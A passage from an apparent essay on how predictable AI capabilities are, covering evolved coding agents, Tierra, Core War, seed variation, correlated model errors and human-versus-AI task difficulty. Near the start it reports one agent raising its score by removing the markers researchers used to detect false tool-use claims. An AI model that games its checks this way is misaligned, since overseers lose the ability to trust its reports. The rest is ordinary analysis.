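The scores could reasonably be expected to rise, since the system kept trying changes and favoured agents that scored well. The sequence of changes that led to the best agent was harder to predict. Twice, an ancestor of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than its parent, so someone who followed only the current top scorer would have dismissed the lineage that eventually produced the best agent. One SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, so checking whether a rerun would produce the same features is slow.

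The side effects were also hard to foresee. The agent bred on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent bred for Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, less than half the score of the agent bred for it. The two runs used different language models during testing, which may explain part of the difference, but no one could have predicted from the targets' names that one kind of training would carry over so much better. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, one agent raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

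### Tierra

Tierra, Thomas Ray's system of self-copying programs, is the standard example of a digital ecosystem. In Adami's *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, a run begins with one handwritten program of 82 instructions, which copies itself until the memory is full. The system then removes programs from the top of a queue, mostly the oldest, to make room for new ones. Random changes to the code create variation, and nobody scores the programs.

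Adami gives a simple approximation for the number of offspring a program has in its lifetime:

offspring = α ÷ average α

Here α is the processor time a program gets each turn divided by the time it needs to make one copy. Suppose every program gets time for 80 instructions per turn and needs 800 to copy itself. Then α is 0.1 and each program leaves one offspring. A mutant that needs only 400 instructions has an α of 0.2 and leaves two. Once its descendants have taken over, the average α is also 0.2, so they leave one each again and need a further improvement to get ahead.

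The formula suggests that copying will get faster, but it doesn't predict how the programs will affect one another. The programs that borrowed their neighbours' copying instructions were parasites, so their copying time depended on having a host nearby. According to The Brighter Side of News, hosts then evolved resistance, other programs exploited the parasites, and cheats invaded groups that cooperated.

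Adami reports that the details of Tierra are unpredictable but its collective behaviour is reproducible. *Models of Extinction* reports, for example, that the lifetimes of "species" in Tierra roughly follow a power law. Each time the lifetime doubles, the number of species that last at least that long falls by about the same factor. As with the chaotic logistic map, someone could estimate how many species will last a long time without knowing which ones.

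| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Changes that a language model proposes | Random changes and copying errors |
| What leads to more offspring | High scores on tests that people chose | Fast copying and success against other programs |
| Fairly safe forecast | Scores on those tests will rise | Copying will get faster |
| Hard to foresee | Which features will appear, and their side effects | Parasites, and what will beat them |

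The boundary between the two scenarios is not sharp. Ray chose Tierra's instruction set and the rules for memory and processor time. An operator can also become a breeder through a small change that Adami mentions, which is to reward a program for a useful task by moving it down the queue so that it lives longer.

### What each scenario allows a forecaster to know

In the breeder scenario, a forecaster can look up the target. If companies compete on a public coding test, scores on that test will probably rise, though the timing may be unpredictable. The forecaster knows much less about abilities that nobody tests, which may improve along with the target, stay the same or get worse.

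In an ecosystem, the abilities that help a system spread depend on its rivals, as the parasites in Tierra show, so a forecaster's initial list of useful abilities would soon be outdated.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry still make a general forecast about ecosystems, writing in their abstract that selfish replication "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation. Tierra supports this, but newer evidence suggests that the outcome depends on the environment. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-copying programs had limited energy and partly conflicting interests. They developed lasting strategies that did not destroy other programs, even when they had to earn their energy by solving tasks together.

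Some ecosystem forecasts may therefore be possible, but they concern general strategies such as cheating and cooperation. An employer could not use them to predict whether a future system will be better at reading contracts or at planning a delivery route. The reversal prediction is about abilities like these, so it depends on what people or markets reward.

### Rerunning an arms race

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested a case between the two scenarios in 96 runs. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors. The researchers kept the scoring rule the same, rewarding warriors for surviving and outlasting opponents. But each round's winner joined the opponents that later warriors had to beat, so the best strategy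 could change.

Each run started from a different warrior. Kumar and colleagues tested the evolved warriors against 317 that people had written. Over successive rounds, the evolved warriors beat or drew with more of these opponents. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in how they did against each opponent, but their code did not become more alike. A forecaster who had seen some of the runs could therefore have predicted something useful about how warriors in another run would behave, but little about their code.

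The convergence was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Some of the convergence may have occurred simply because warriors that beat nearly everyone have similar results whatever their tactics. The same language model also made every change, so runs with different models might have ended further apart.

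The same experiment shows how prediction can work in a system that is sensitive to details. A small change to a warrior's code can reverse the outcome of a battle, and many individual battles were hard to predict. Their average was easier to predict. A simple statistical model given only the code explained about 46 percent of the variation in how many human-written opponents a warrior could beat or draw with.

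### Training the same model again

Developers can also retrain a neural network with a different random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. If those details made little difference, every run would produce much the same model.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 copies had the same pretraining and the same training examples, and differed only in the order of those examples and the starting values of the final layer. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions.

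The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a model could misjudge by looking only at shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the actor" does not imply "The actor thanked the judge", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, the copies scored anywhere from 0 to 66.2 percent. Someone who had seen only the ordinary test results could have forecast another copy's ordinary score well, but could have forecast almost nothing about its score on the swapped sentences.

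D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explained the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many solutions can fit the training data and do equally well on similar test data, so chance details help decide which one a network learns. The researchers found such differences between models in language, image recognition and medicine. For example, models for detecting eye disease did about equally well on the usual images but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. Equally fit populations of Lenski's bacteria could likewise differ in how they did on a new food.

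These results are old and come from small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues report on 50 complete pretraining runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes. Training mostly followed a consistent course whatever the random seed, though a few runs went badly wrong. This suggests that chance affects the general course of pretraining less than it affects a narrow skill that the training examples barely determine. But the largest of these models had 410 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than today's leading models have.

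Seeds can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks. On some tasks, the copies divided into a group that learned the skill and a group that did not, and the chance of learning it changed gradually with size. If the chance is 10 percent for a small model, 50 percent for a medium one and 90 percent for a large one, someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depends on luck. Training a hundred of each would show the odds rising steadily, and may make it possible to forecast them for the next size.

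Training a leading model a hundred times would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much its abilities depend on its random seed. The nearest substitute is to compare models from different companies.

### Why models from different companies are alike

If accidents decided most of what a model learns, models from different companies should have little in common beyond their correct answers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal representations of different networks. A representation is the long list of numbers a network turns an input into, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The researchers checked whether networks gave each item the same nearest neighbours. For example, two networks might both place a photograph of a wolf closest to photographs of dogs.

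The better the image models were, the more similar their representations were. Better language models also represented captions more like image models represented the matching pictures. The hypothesis is that networks are converging on the same representation of reality because they all learn from data produced by the same world. If so, some features of future models should be predictable regardless of the random seed or which company trains them. But the similarity between language and image models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the items that a language model placed closest to a caption still differed from those that an image model placed closest to the matching picture.

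Models also make similar mistakes. If two models each miss 20 questions in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, they should miss about four of the same ones. If they share 12, their mistakes are probably related. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for the overlap expected from the models' accuracy and takes into account which answers they favour. They found that language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

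Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures were different.

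Shared data probably explains much of this. Companies train on many of the same websites and books, so a common mistake can enter all their models. Some also train models on the answers of other models, which passes mistakes on directly. These models resemble Lenski's 12 populations, which had the same ancestor and the same food, more than they resemble independent replays of evolution.

Shared benchmarks add to the similarity because developers tend to keep whatever raises the same scores. They can also make models look more alike than they are, because some answer keys contain errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them with a wrong key, and two models each know the true answer to 95 percent of the questions, with unrelated gaps in their knowledge. The test will mark each model wrong on about 69 questions. About 22 of those will be the same for both models, compared with five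 if the marks were unrelated, and both models will have been right on most of the 22. The same 20 faulty questions would matter little for two weak models that each miss 250. Faulty keys could therefore account for part of the trend towards more similar mistakes in better models.

The cause of the similarity matters much more for long-term forecasts than for short-term ones. If several companies' models fail at the same kind of question, a rival model trained on similar data will probably fail at it too, whatever the cause. But over time, similarity that comes from the structure of the world should persist when training methods change, while similarity that comes from common data and benchmarks could disappear when companies change them. Researchers could separate the two causes by training models on collections of data that don't overlap and testing them on questions that no developer has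 used as a target.

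## Do AI systems fail where humans fail?

Models from different companies tend to miss the same questions, but people may find those questions easy. Researchers can check this by comparing people and AI on kinds of task or on single questions. Comparing kinds of task might show that logic puzzles are hard for both, but that counting the objects in a picture is hard only for AI. Comparing single questions shows whether a logic puzzle that most people get wrong is also one that most models get wrong. The two comparisons can give different results, just as two students can both find algebra harder than geometry and still get different algebra questions wrong.

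### Measuring a profile in human units

Morris and colleagues propose a way to compare kinds of task. They take a system's score on each one, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from their average:

z = (system's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

On any task, a z of 1 means the system is one standard deviation better than the average person. In the worked example, z is clipped to between −3 and 3. Without a limit, a task like multiplication, where a computer might be millions of standard deviations ahead, would outweigh all the others. The clipped scores form the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those scores, so it is 0 when a system is ahead of or behind people by the same amount on every task.

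The paper illustrates the method with two versions of Google's Gemini and two tests. The AIME is a 15-question American mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (questions right) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
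| ARC-AGI-1 (percent right) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 | −1.02 | 75 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index, J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z scores. The gap is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is smoother mainly because it is much better at the visual puzzles.

These numbers depend on which people the model is compared with. The AIME is an invitational contest, so its average comes from students who are already good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its J to about 2. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration.

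### Why the index cannot show a reversal

J measures how far a system's pattern departs from the human one, but not in which direction. Suppose people average 60 percent on one task and 40 percent on another, with a standard deviation of 20 on both. A system that scores 40 and 60 reverses the human order, while one that scores 80 and 20 keeps the order but widens the gap. The first has z scores of −1 and +1 and the second has +1 and −1, so J is 1 for both.

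The full profile has the same limitation, because subtracting the human average hides whether people find a task hard. Checking whether z tends to be high where the human average is low doesn't solve this. Because z is calculated by subtracting that average, even a system whose scores were unrelated to ours would tend to have its largest leads on the tasks we do worst. A fair test for a complementary profile has to compare the system's scores with the human scores, as the correlations in the invented three-task example do.

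### Tasks that take people longer

The best-known evidence that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI systems comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took skilled people a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

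Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 attempted the tasks, usually eight times each. The longer a task took people, the less often the models completed it. The logarithm of human time explained about 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success rate, a correlation of −0.91. Pairs of individual models had an average correlation of only 0.73. This comparison slightly favors human time as a predictor, because averaging 13 models smooths out the quirks of each.

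METR uses this relationship to describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. But a long task isn't necessarily difficult. Suppose a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will complete 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only 37 percent of hundred-step tasks, even though every step is equally hard. METR also calculated human times from successful attempts and ignored human failure rates, because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. The result therefore links AI failure to how long a task takes people, not directly to whether people fail at it.

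The messiness of a task mattered as well as its length. METR rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as being unfamiliar or having a resource that could run out. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

The strong correlation is partly due to the wide range of task lengths, since 30 hours is about 100,000 times as long as one second. Similarly, age predicts height well in a group of toddlers and adults, but hardly at all among the adults. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. The relationship was strong overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30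 minutes, so tasks that take a person 25 minutes are, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take three.

The relationship between task length and AI success is also weaker in most office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what workers do. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the AI's answer without changes. They judged 60 percent of the answers acceptable, and that rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took ten times as long. In about half of the job families, the researchers detected no relationship. The true relationship may be somewhat steeper, because the workers estimated the times themselves, and errors in those estimates flatten the measured slope.

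The time a task takes a person is an even poorer guide to how hard it is for AI when the tasks come from different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A screen task that took a person one minute was therefore about as hard for AI as a programming task that took a person an hour. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

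*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on long computer tasks, found that the tasks that are hard for people and for AI partly overlap. Of the tasks that should be hard for a skilled person, judging by how long they take, 76.3 percent were also hard for the agents, compared with 57.4 percent of medium tasks and 44.4 percent of easy ones. The paper attributes the agents' difficulty with the easy tasks to the demands of seeing the screen and interacting with it.

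### Questions that people get wrong

Some studies count how many people got each item right. For *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. In one puzzle, the clues describe a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer, and the answer is *advocaat*. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and got 54 percent right on average.

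| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 (2025), percent right | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), percent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 31.4 | 72.5 |
| One | 47 | 50.0 | 90.4 |
| Two | 53 | 68.6 | 93.4 |
| All three | 57 | 78.9 | 95.3 |

Both models did better on puzzles that more people solved, partly because common words were easier for both people and models to find. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles system A in the three-task example. Its overall accuracy was 88.8 percent, far higher than people's, and its lead was largest on the 43 puzzles people found hardest. Someone who looked only at those puzzles might conclude that the model is strong where humans are weak, although it also did worst on them.

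In French trivia, AI models and people tend to find the same questions hard within a topic, but not the same topics. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models answered 60 percent of beginner questions correctly, 52 percent of intermediate ones and 48 percent of expert ones. The researchers then gave five French speakers questions from the models' six best topics and six worst. The models did better than the people on the models' best topics, and worse on the others. This could happen even if people's and models' strengths were unrelated, so it doesn't show that models are strong where people are weak. If they were unrelated, people would do about equally well on both sets of topics, while the models would score high on one and low on the other because the researchers chose the topics by the models' scores.

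Language models can also have trouble with the same sentences as people. Readers of "When the nurse washed the child laughed" tend to assume at first that the nurse washed the child, and have to start again when they reach "laughed". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that structures that are hard for people are also hard for language models. Strong models did much better than people on some of them, such as sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but were closer to human accuracy on garden-path sentences. The paper notes that models and people may not struggle in the same way, even when they find the same structures hard. Models' errors aren't always human-like either. One of the models that Itzhak and colleagues tested for belief bias was biased in the opposite direction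 from people.

### Tasks that most people solve

The strongest recent evidence for a reversal comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of 136 simple tasks, each in four slightly different versions. In one task, models had to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them.

Models now get most of these tasks right. The best of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent correctly, and the weakest 68.7 percent. People, who saw only the original versions and worked without calculators or other tools, got 90.8 percent right. The best models are therefore more accurate than a single unaided person, even on a test made from things that models have gotten wrong.

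Consistency is a harder standard. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each of a task's four versions four times. GPT-6.2 Astra would do so on 92.4 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 73.7 percent. Nobody tested people this way. A person with a 90.8 percent chance of being right on each independent attempt would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time. People would probably do better than that on tasks they understand, but they would not be perfect.

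When the tasks were grouped by kind, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76 percent, and most accurate on visual ones, at 84 percent. The models showed the opposite order, with 98 percent on the mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83 percent on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between the human and AI rankings was −0.64. Logical deduction was the worst category for people, while models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

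However, the way the researchers chose the tasks may have produced part of this pattern. They kept a task only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Models rarely fail at simple deduction, so a deduction problem would probably have to be long or fiddly to make one fail, and people would make mistakes on it too. A picture of overlapping keys might confuse a model without troubling people. The filter could therefore have lowered human scores on deduction more than on vision.

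The human errors were also often clerical. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one. A computer program would not make this mistake, and people might have done much better on the mathematical tasks if they had been allowed to use one.

The reversal largely disappears when individual tasks are compared. Models solved 89 percent of the tasks that all four people had solved, and 93 percent of those that three had solved. The researchers had already removed every task that fewer than three people solved, so the remaining tasks varied little in how hard they were for people.

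In 8 percent of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a riddle without noticing that a detail had changed. When the researchers asked people about an event that never happened, three out of four made a similar mistake and named a real treaty.

Word puzzles give clearer examples of single items that only models find hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 83.4 percent of people found the word "loll", while models missed it 98.3 percent of the time. Models also nearly always missed "data", "toon" and "papa", although these words were clearly in their vocabulary. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, describes one that 67 percent of people correctly answered with "lantern" but GPT-4o often answered with "torch".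 These examples were selected because people and models differed on them, so they show that such failures exist, but not that they are typical.

### Error consistency

To measure agreement on single items, researchers need to separate shared difficulty from accuracy. Two judges who are each right 95 percent of the time will agree on at least 90 items in 100 even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

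κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree on an item when both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. If each is right 80 percent of the time, both are right on 64 percent of items (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 0.68. On a test of 100 items, each judge makes 20 errors, and kappa depends on how many of them they share:

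| Errors in common | Items on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

If two judges are each right 80 percent of the time and never err on the same item, kappa is only (0.60 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = −0.25. For judges who are right 95 percent of the time, the lowest possible value is about −0.05. Kappa could be −1 only if both judges were right exactly half the time and always on different items. When two judges are accurate, a kappa slightly below zero can therefore be the strongest possible sign that their errors are separate.

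High accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. If a person is right 80 percent of the time and a model 96 percent, kappa would be only 0.29 even if the person made all of the model's errors. As *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains, a model's kappa with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100 percent. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a model that compared rotated shapes with 96 percent accuracy. Its kappas with two groups of people were 0.01 and 0.08, and its accuracy alone would have kept them low.

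Kappa is noisy on small tests. With 100 items and two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, chance alone would push kappa above 0.1 or below −0.1 in about a third of cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) provides a significance test that compares the observed kappa with those of simulated judges whose errors are independent.

### How consistent models and people are

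Most of the published measurements are for vision. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with distorted images, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 for models and people. *HumanVQA* (2026) has the newest figures, from 20 models and human volunteers who answered questions about pictures. The most human-like results reached about 0.4. The kappa between one person and the others was 0.63 or 0.51 in the two conditions with longer viewing, and 0.37 or 0.39 when people saw the picture briefly.

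These models therefore share more errors with people than expected by chance, but fewer than people share with one another when they have time to look. Differences in accuracy probably explain some of the gap. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that such differences partly explain the low values in an influential earlier comparison of people and image classifiers.

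People also vary a great deal. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared how 45 vision models and ten people group the elements of an image. Agreement between two people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model whose kappa with one person is 0.4 could therefore agree with that person more than another person does.

The same paper shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance between a model's successes and the share of people who get each item right. It is positive when the model does better on the items that more people solve. This makes it possible to estimate kappa for language models from the results of the Dutch puzzles:

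| Pair | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 and a person | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and a person | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as the people, at 59 percent, and its errors overlapped with a person's almost as much as two people's errors overlap with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol had a much lower kappa, but because it was right 89 percent of the time, its kappa would have been only about 0.26 even if all its errors had been on puzzles that nobody solved. Neither model shows any sign of a reversal, at least on Dutch word puzzles. The same calculation for the models and people who took Google's test of simple tasks gives about −0.03, or practically no relationship.

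### How the choice of test affects the answer

These results differ partly because researchers chose the tasks differently. Suppose a person and an AI each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their errors are unrelated. Both will miss about 10 of the same questions, leaving about 90 that only the AI gets wrong. On a test made from those 90, the person will score 100 percent and the AI zero. A test made from the 90 or so questions that only the person gets wrong would give the opposite result.

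Real filters are less extreme, but they are common. Kwa and colleagues warn that researchers often select benchmark questions because current models struggle with them, as with HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, and that this biases the comparison with people. METR also notes that some visual puzzle collections, in a group that includes ARC-AGI, were deliberately made harder for AI than for people. Google's researchers kept tasks that models failed, then removed 64 of the 315 because fewer than three out of four people could solve them. That is a reasonable way to find simple tasks that AI gets wrong, but a poor way to estimate how often AI fails at simple tasks.

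A filter also affects the scores of later models. A new AI that answers 90 percent of all questions correctly, with errors unrelated to the old model's, would score about 90 percent on the 90 questions that the old model failed. The jump from zero would look like dramatic progress, even though the new model is no better overall.

METR's task collection has a different bias. METR's researchers did not try to make the tasks as hard as possible for AI, and they wrote the shortest ones before seeing how any AI did on them. But a computer can score all of the tasks, and most need no vision, so the collection leaves out much of the visual work on which models do worst compared with people. This makes it more likely to show that people and AI find the same tasks hard.

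Narayanan has proposed testing Moravec's paradox by measuring how hard each task is for people and for AI. The test would be fairer if researchers chose the tasks without regard to who could do them. Mertens and colleagues came close to this by starting from a government list, but they removed tasks on which AI would save workers less than 10 percent of their time, by GPT-4's estimate. They also collected ratings only of the AI's answers, so its failures can't be compared with human ones.

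## Do AI's weak spots disappear as it improves?

Comparisons of people and AI go out of date quickly because each new model changes what AI can do. The weaknesses AI has relative to people can change in three ways. Developers may bring a weak ability up to the level of AI's strong ones. An ability may stay weak by AI's own standards but pass the human level. Or AI may attempt new tasks and do some of them badly.

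### Which gaps have closed?

| Ability | Earlier result | Latest result | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit arithmetic | 29% of two-digit multiplications (GPT-3, 2020) | Exact, if the model can run code | Closed with a tool |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 92% (o3, early 2025) | 98.5% (November 2026) | Closed, as far as the test can show |
| Harder visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 37.6% (Opus 4.5, late 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | Nearly closed |
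| Unseen video games (ARC-AGI-3) | 0.26% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | Past the typical person |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath) | About 25% (early 2025) | 98% on the hardest tier (2026) | Far past most people |
| Long software tasks | About 4 minutes of human work (GPT-4, 2023) | About level with a skilled generalist (August 2026) | Near the human level |
| Learning after training | Could not learn on the job (early 2025) | Learns a new game while playing it | Partly open |
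| Robot manipulation | Hours to pick up a few blocks (early 1970s) | Simulated tests of the newest general models | Open |

Arithmetic was an odd weakness for a computer program. When OpenAI reported GPT-3's arithmetic results in 2020, the model had to produce each answer directly as text. A model that can write and run a short program can use the processor to multiply reliably. A model's arithmetic score now depends mostly on whether the testers let it run code.

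The early 2025 figures for o3 and FrontierMath come from *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, which also reports that OpenAI spent about $2,900 per puzzle to get the o3 result. A person can often see the key idea of one of these puzzles in ten seconds. Mathematics is different, because a typical adult could probably not solve a single FrontierMath problem, so only experts were ever ahead of AI on them.

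The ARC-AGI tests have the best record over time, because their designers chose tasks that people find easy and have scored dozens of models on them. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 2026 scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. A model that scores 95.8 percent therefore falls short of what a group of people can do together, but some individuals in the group may have scored lower than the model.

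### Video games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize (2026) released it on 25 March, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored 0.26 percent. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent in early September.

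That last figure depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, used for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in that setup and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's own software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Much of the remaining gap therefore came from a lack of memory, which engineers could supply without retraining the model.

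ARC Prize had expected people to keep one advantage, because even an AI that could finish a game might need far more trial and error to work out the rules. To set a human baseline, the testers recruited about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

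This looks like the second outcome, in which AI passes people but stays weaker there than elsewhere. Needing half as many actions is a modest lead compared with the one computers have in arithmetic, and it is measured against the median player rather than the best ones.

Cheaper models have not caught up. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 percent on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 percent on those games. An employer who reads that AI has overcome a weakness therefore has reason to check whether this is true of the model it can afford.

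### Learning, long projects and robots

A model that works out the rules of a game is learning from experience after training, but only in a limited sense. It stores what it learns in its notes and saved reasoning, while its billions of adjustable numbers stay the same. Over a year in a job, an employee also has to learn and remember things that nobody states as rules. The games are a poor test of that because their mechanics are fixed and their goals are definite.

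New weaknesses appear in open-ended work. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to do research on their own. They reviewed the literature competently, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and reviewers rejected the papers. Nobody could have observed these weaknesses in a model that couldn't work alone for an hour.

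METR's time horizon is the best evidence of change on long software tasks. A formula that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted to METR's data gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimated in late August that the best models were about level with a skilled generalist on long computer tasks, including software. Its human baselines for these tasks come from only a few measurements, so models could be some way above or below that level.

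Robotics is the hardest case to judge. Some researchers train dedicated models, such as π0.5, to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In November, *ManipScope* (2026) instead tested general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, as agents that use software tools to make a robot handle objects. All of its experiments were in simulation, and the paper warns that they do not establish real-world safety or reliability. Success in a simulator would show that a model can choose sensible movements, but not that a real gripper can carry them out on a wet glass or a tangled cable, which is the part that Moravec's paradox is about.

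### When people could still help a chess program

Chess has the longest record of people and programs playing as teams. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine with 480 chips designed for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it won only two games, lost one and drew three. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Giving both men the same help with calculation seems to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

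In 2005, an online chess tournament let any combination of people and programs enter as a team. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than skill at chess.

The usual explanation is that programs of that period calculated far ahead but judged slow, strategic positions poorly, so people could help with those. Programmers later added neural networks to judge these positions. Stockfish, a free program that combines such networks with search, would now easily beat any human player. The Algorithmic Bridge writes that it took little more than 20 years to go from hoping that brute force might solve chess to finding it "impossible for humans to help".

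The 2005 result comes from one tournament, and nobody entered the winners' programs on the same computers without the winners' help. The amateurs who won may have contributed good chess ideas, or they may just have picked the right program for each position. It is just as uncertain when people stopped being useful, because top programs draw most of their games against one another, and a small human contribution would be hard to detect in the results. The chess record supports the claim that a complementary profile can disappear within a couple of decades, but it isn't precise enough to identify the year.

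### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs became far better than people but kept a weakness that amateurs could exploit. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo, a free program, is even stronger, but *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) reports that an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat it in 2022.

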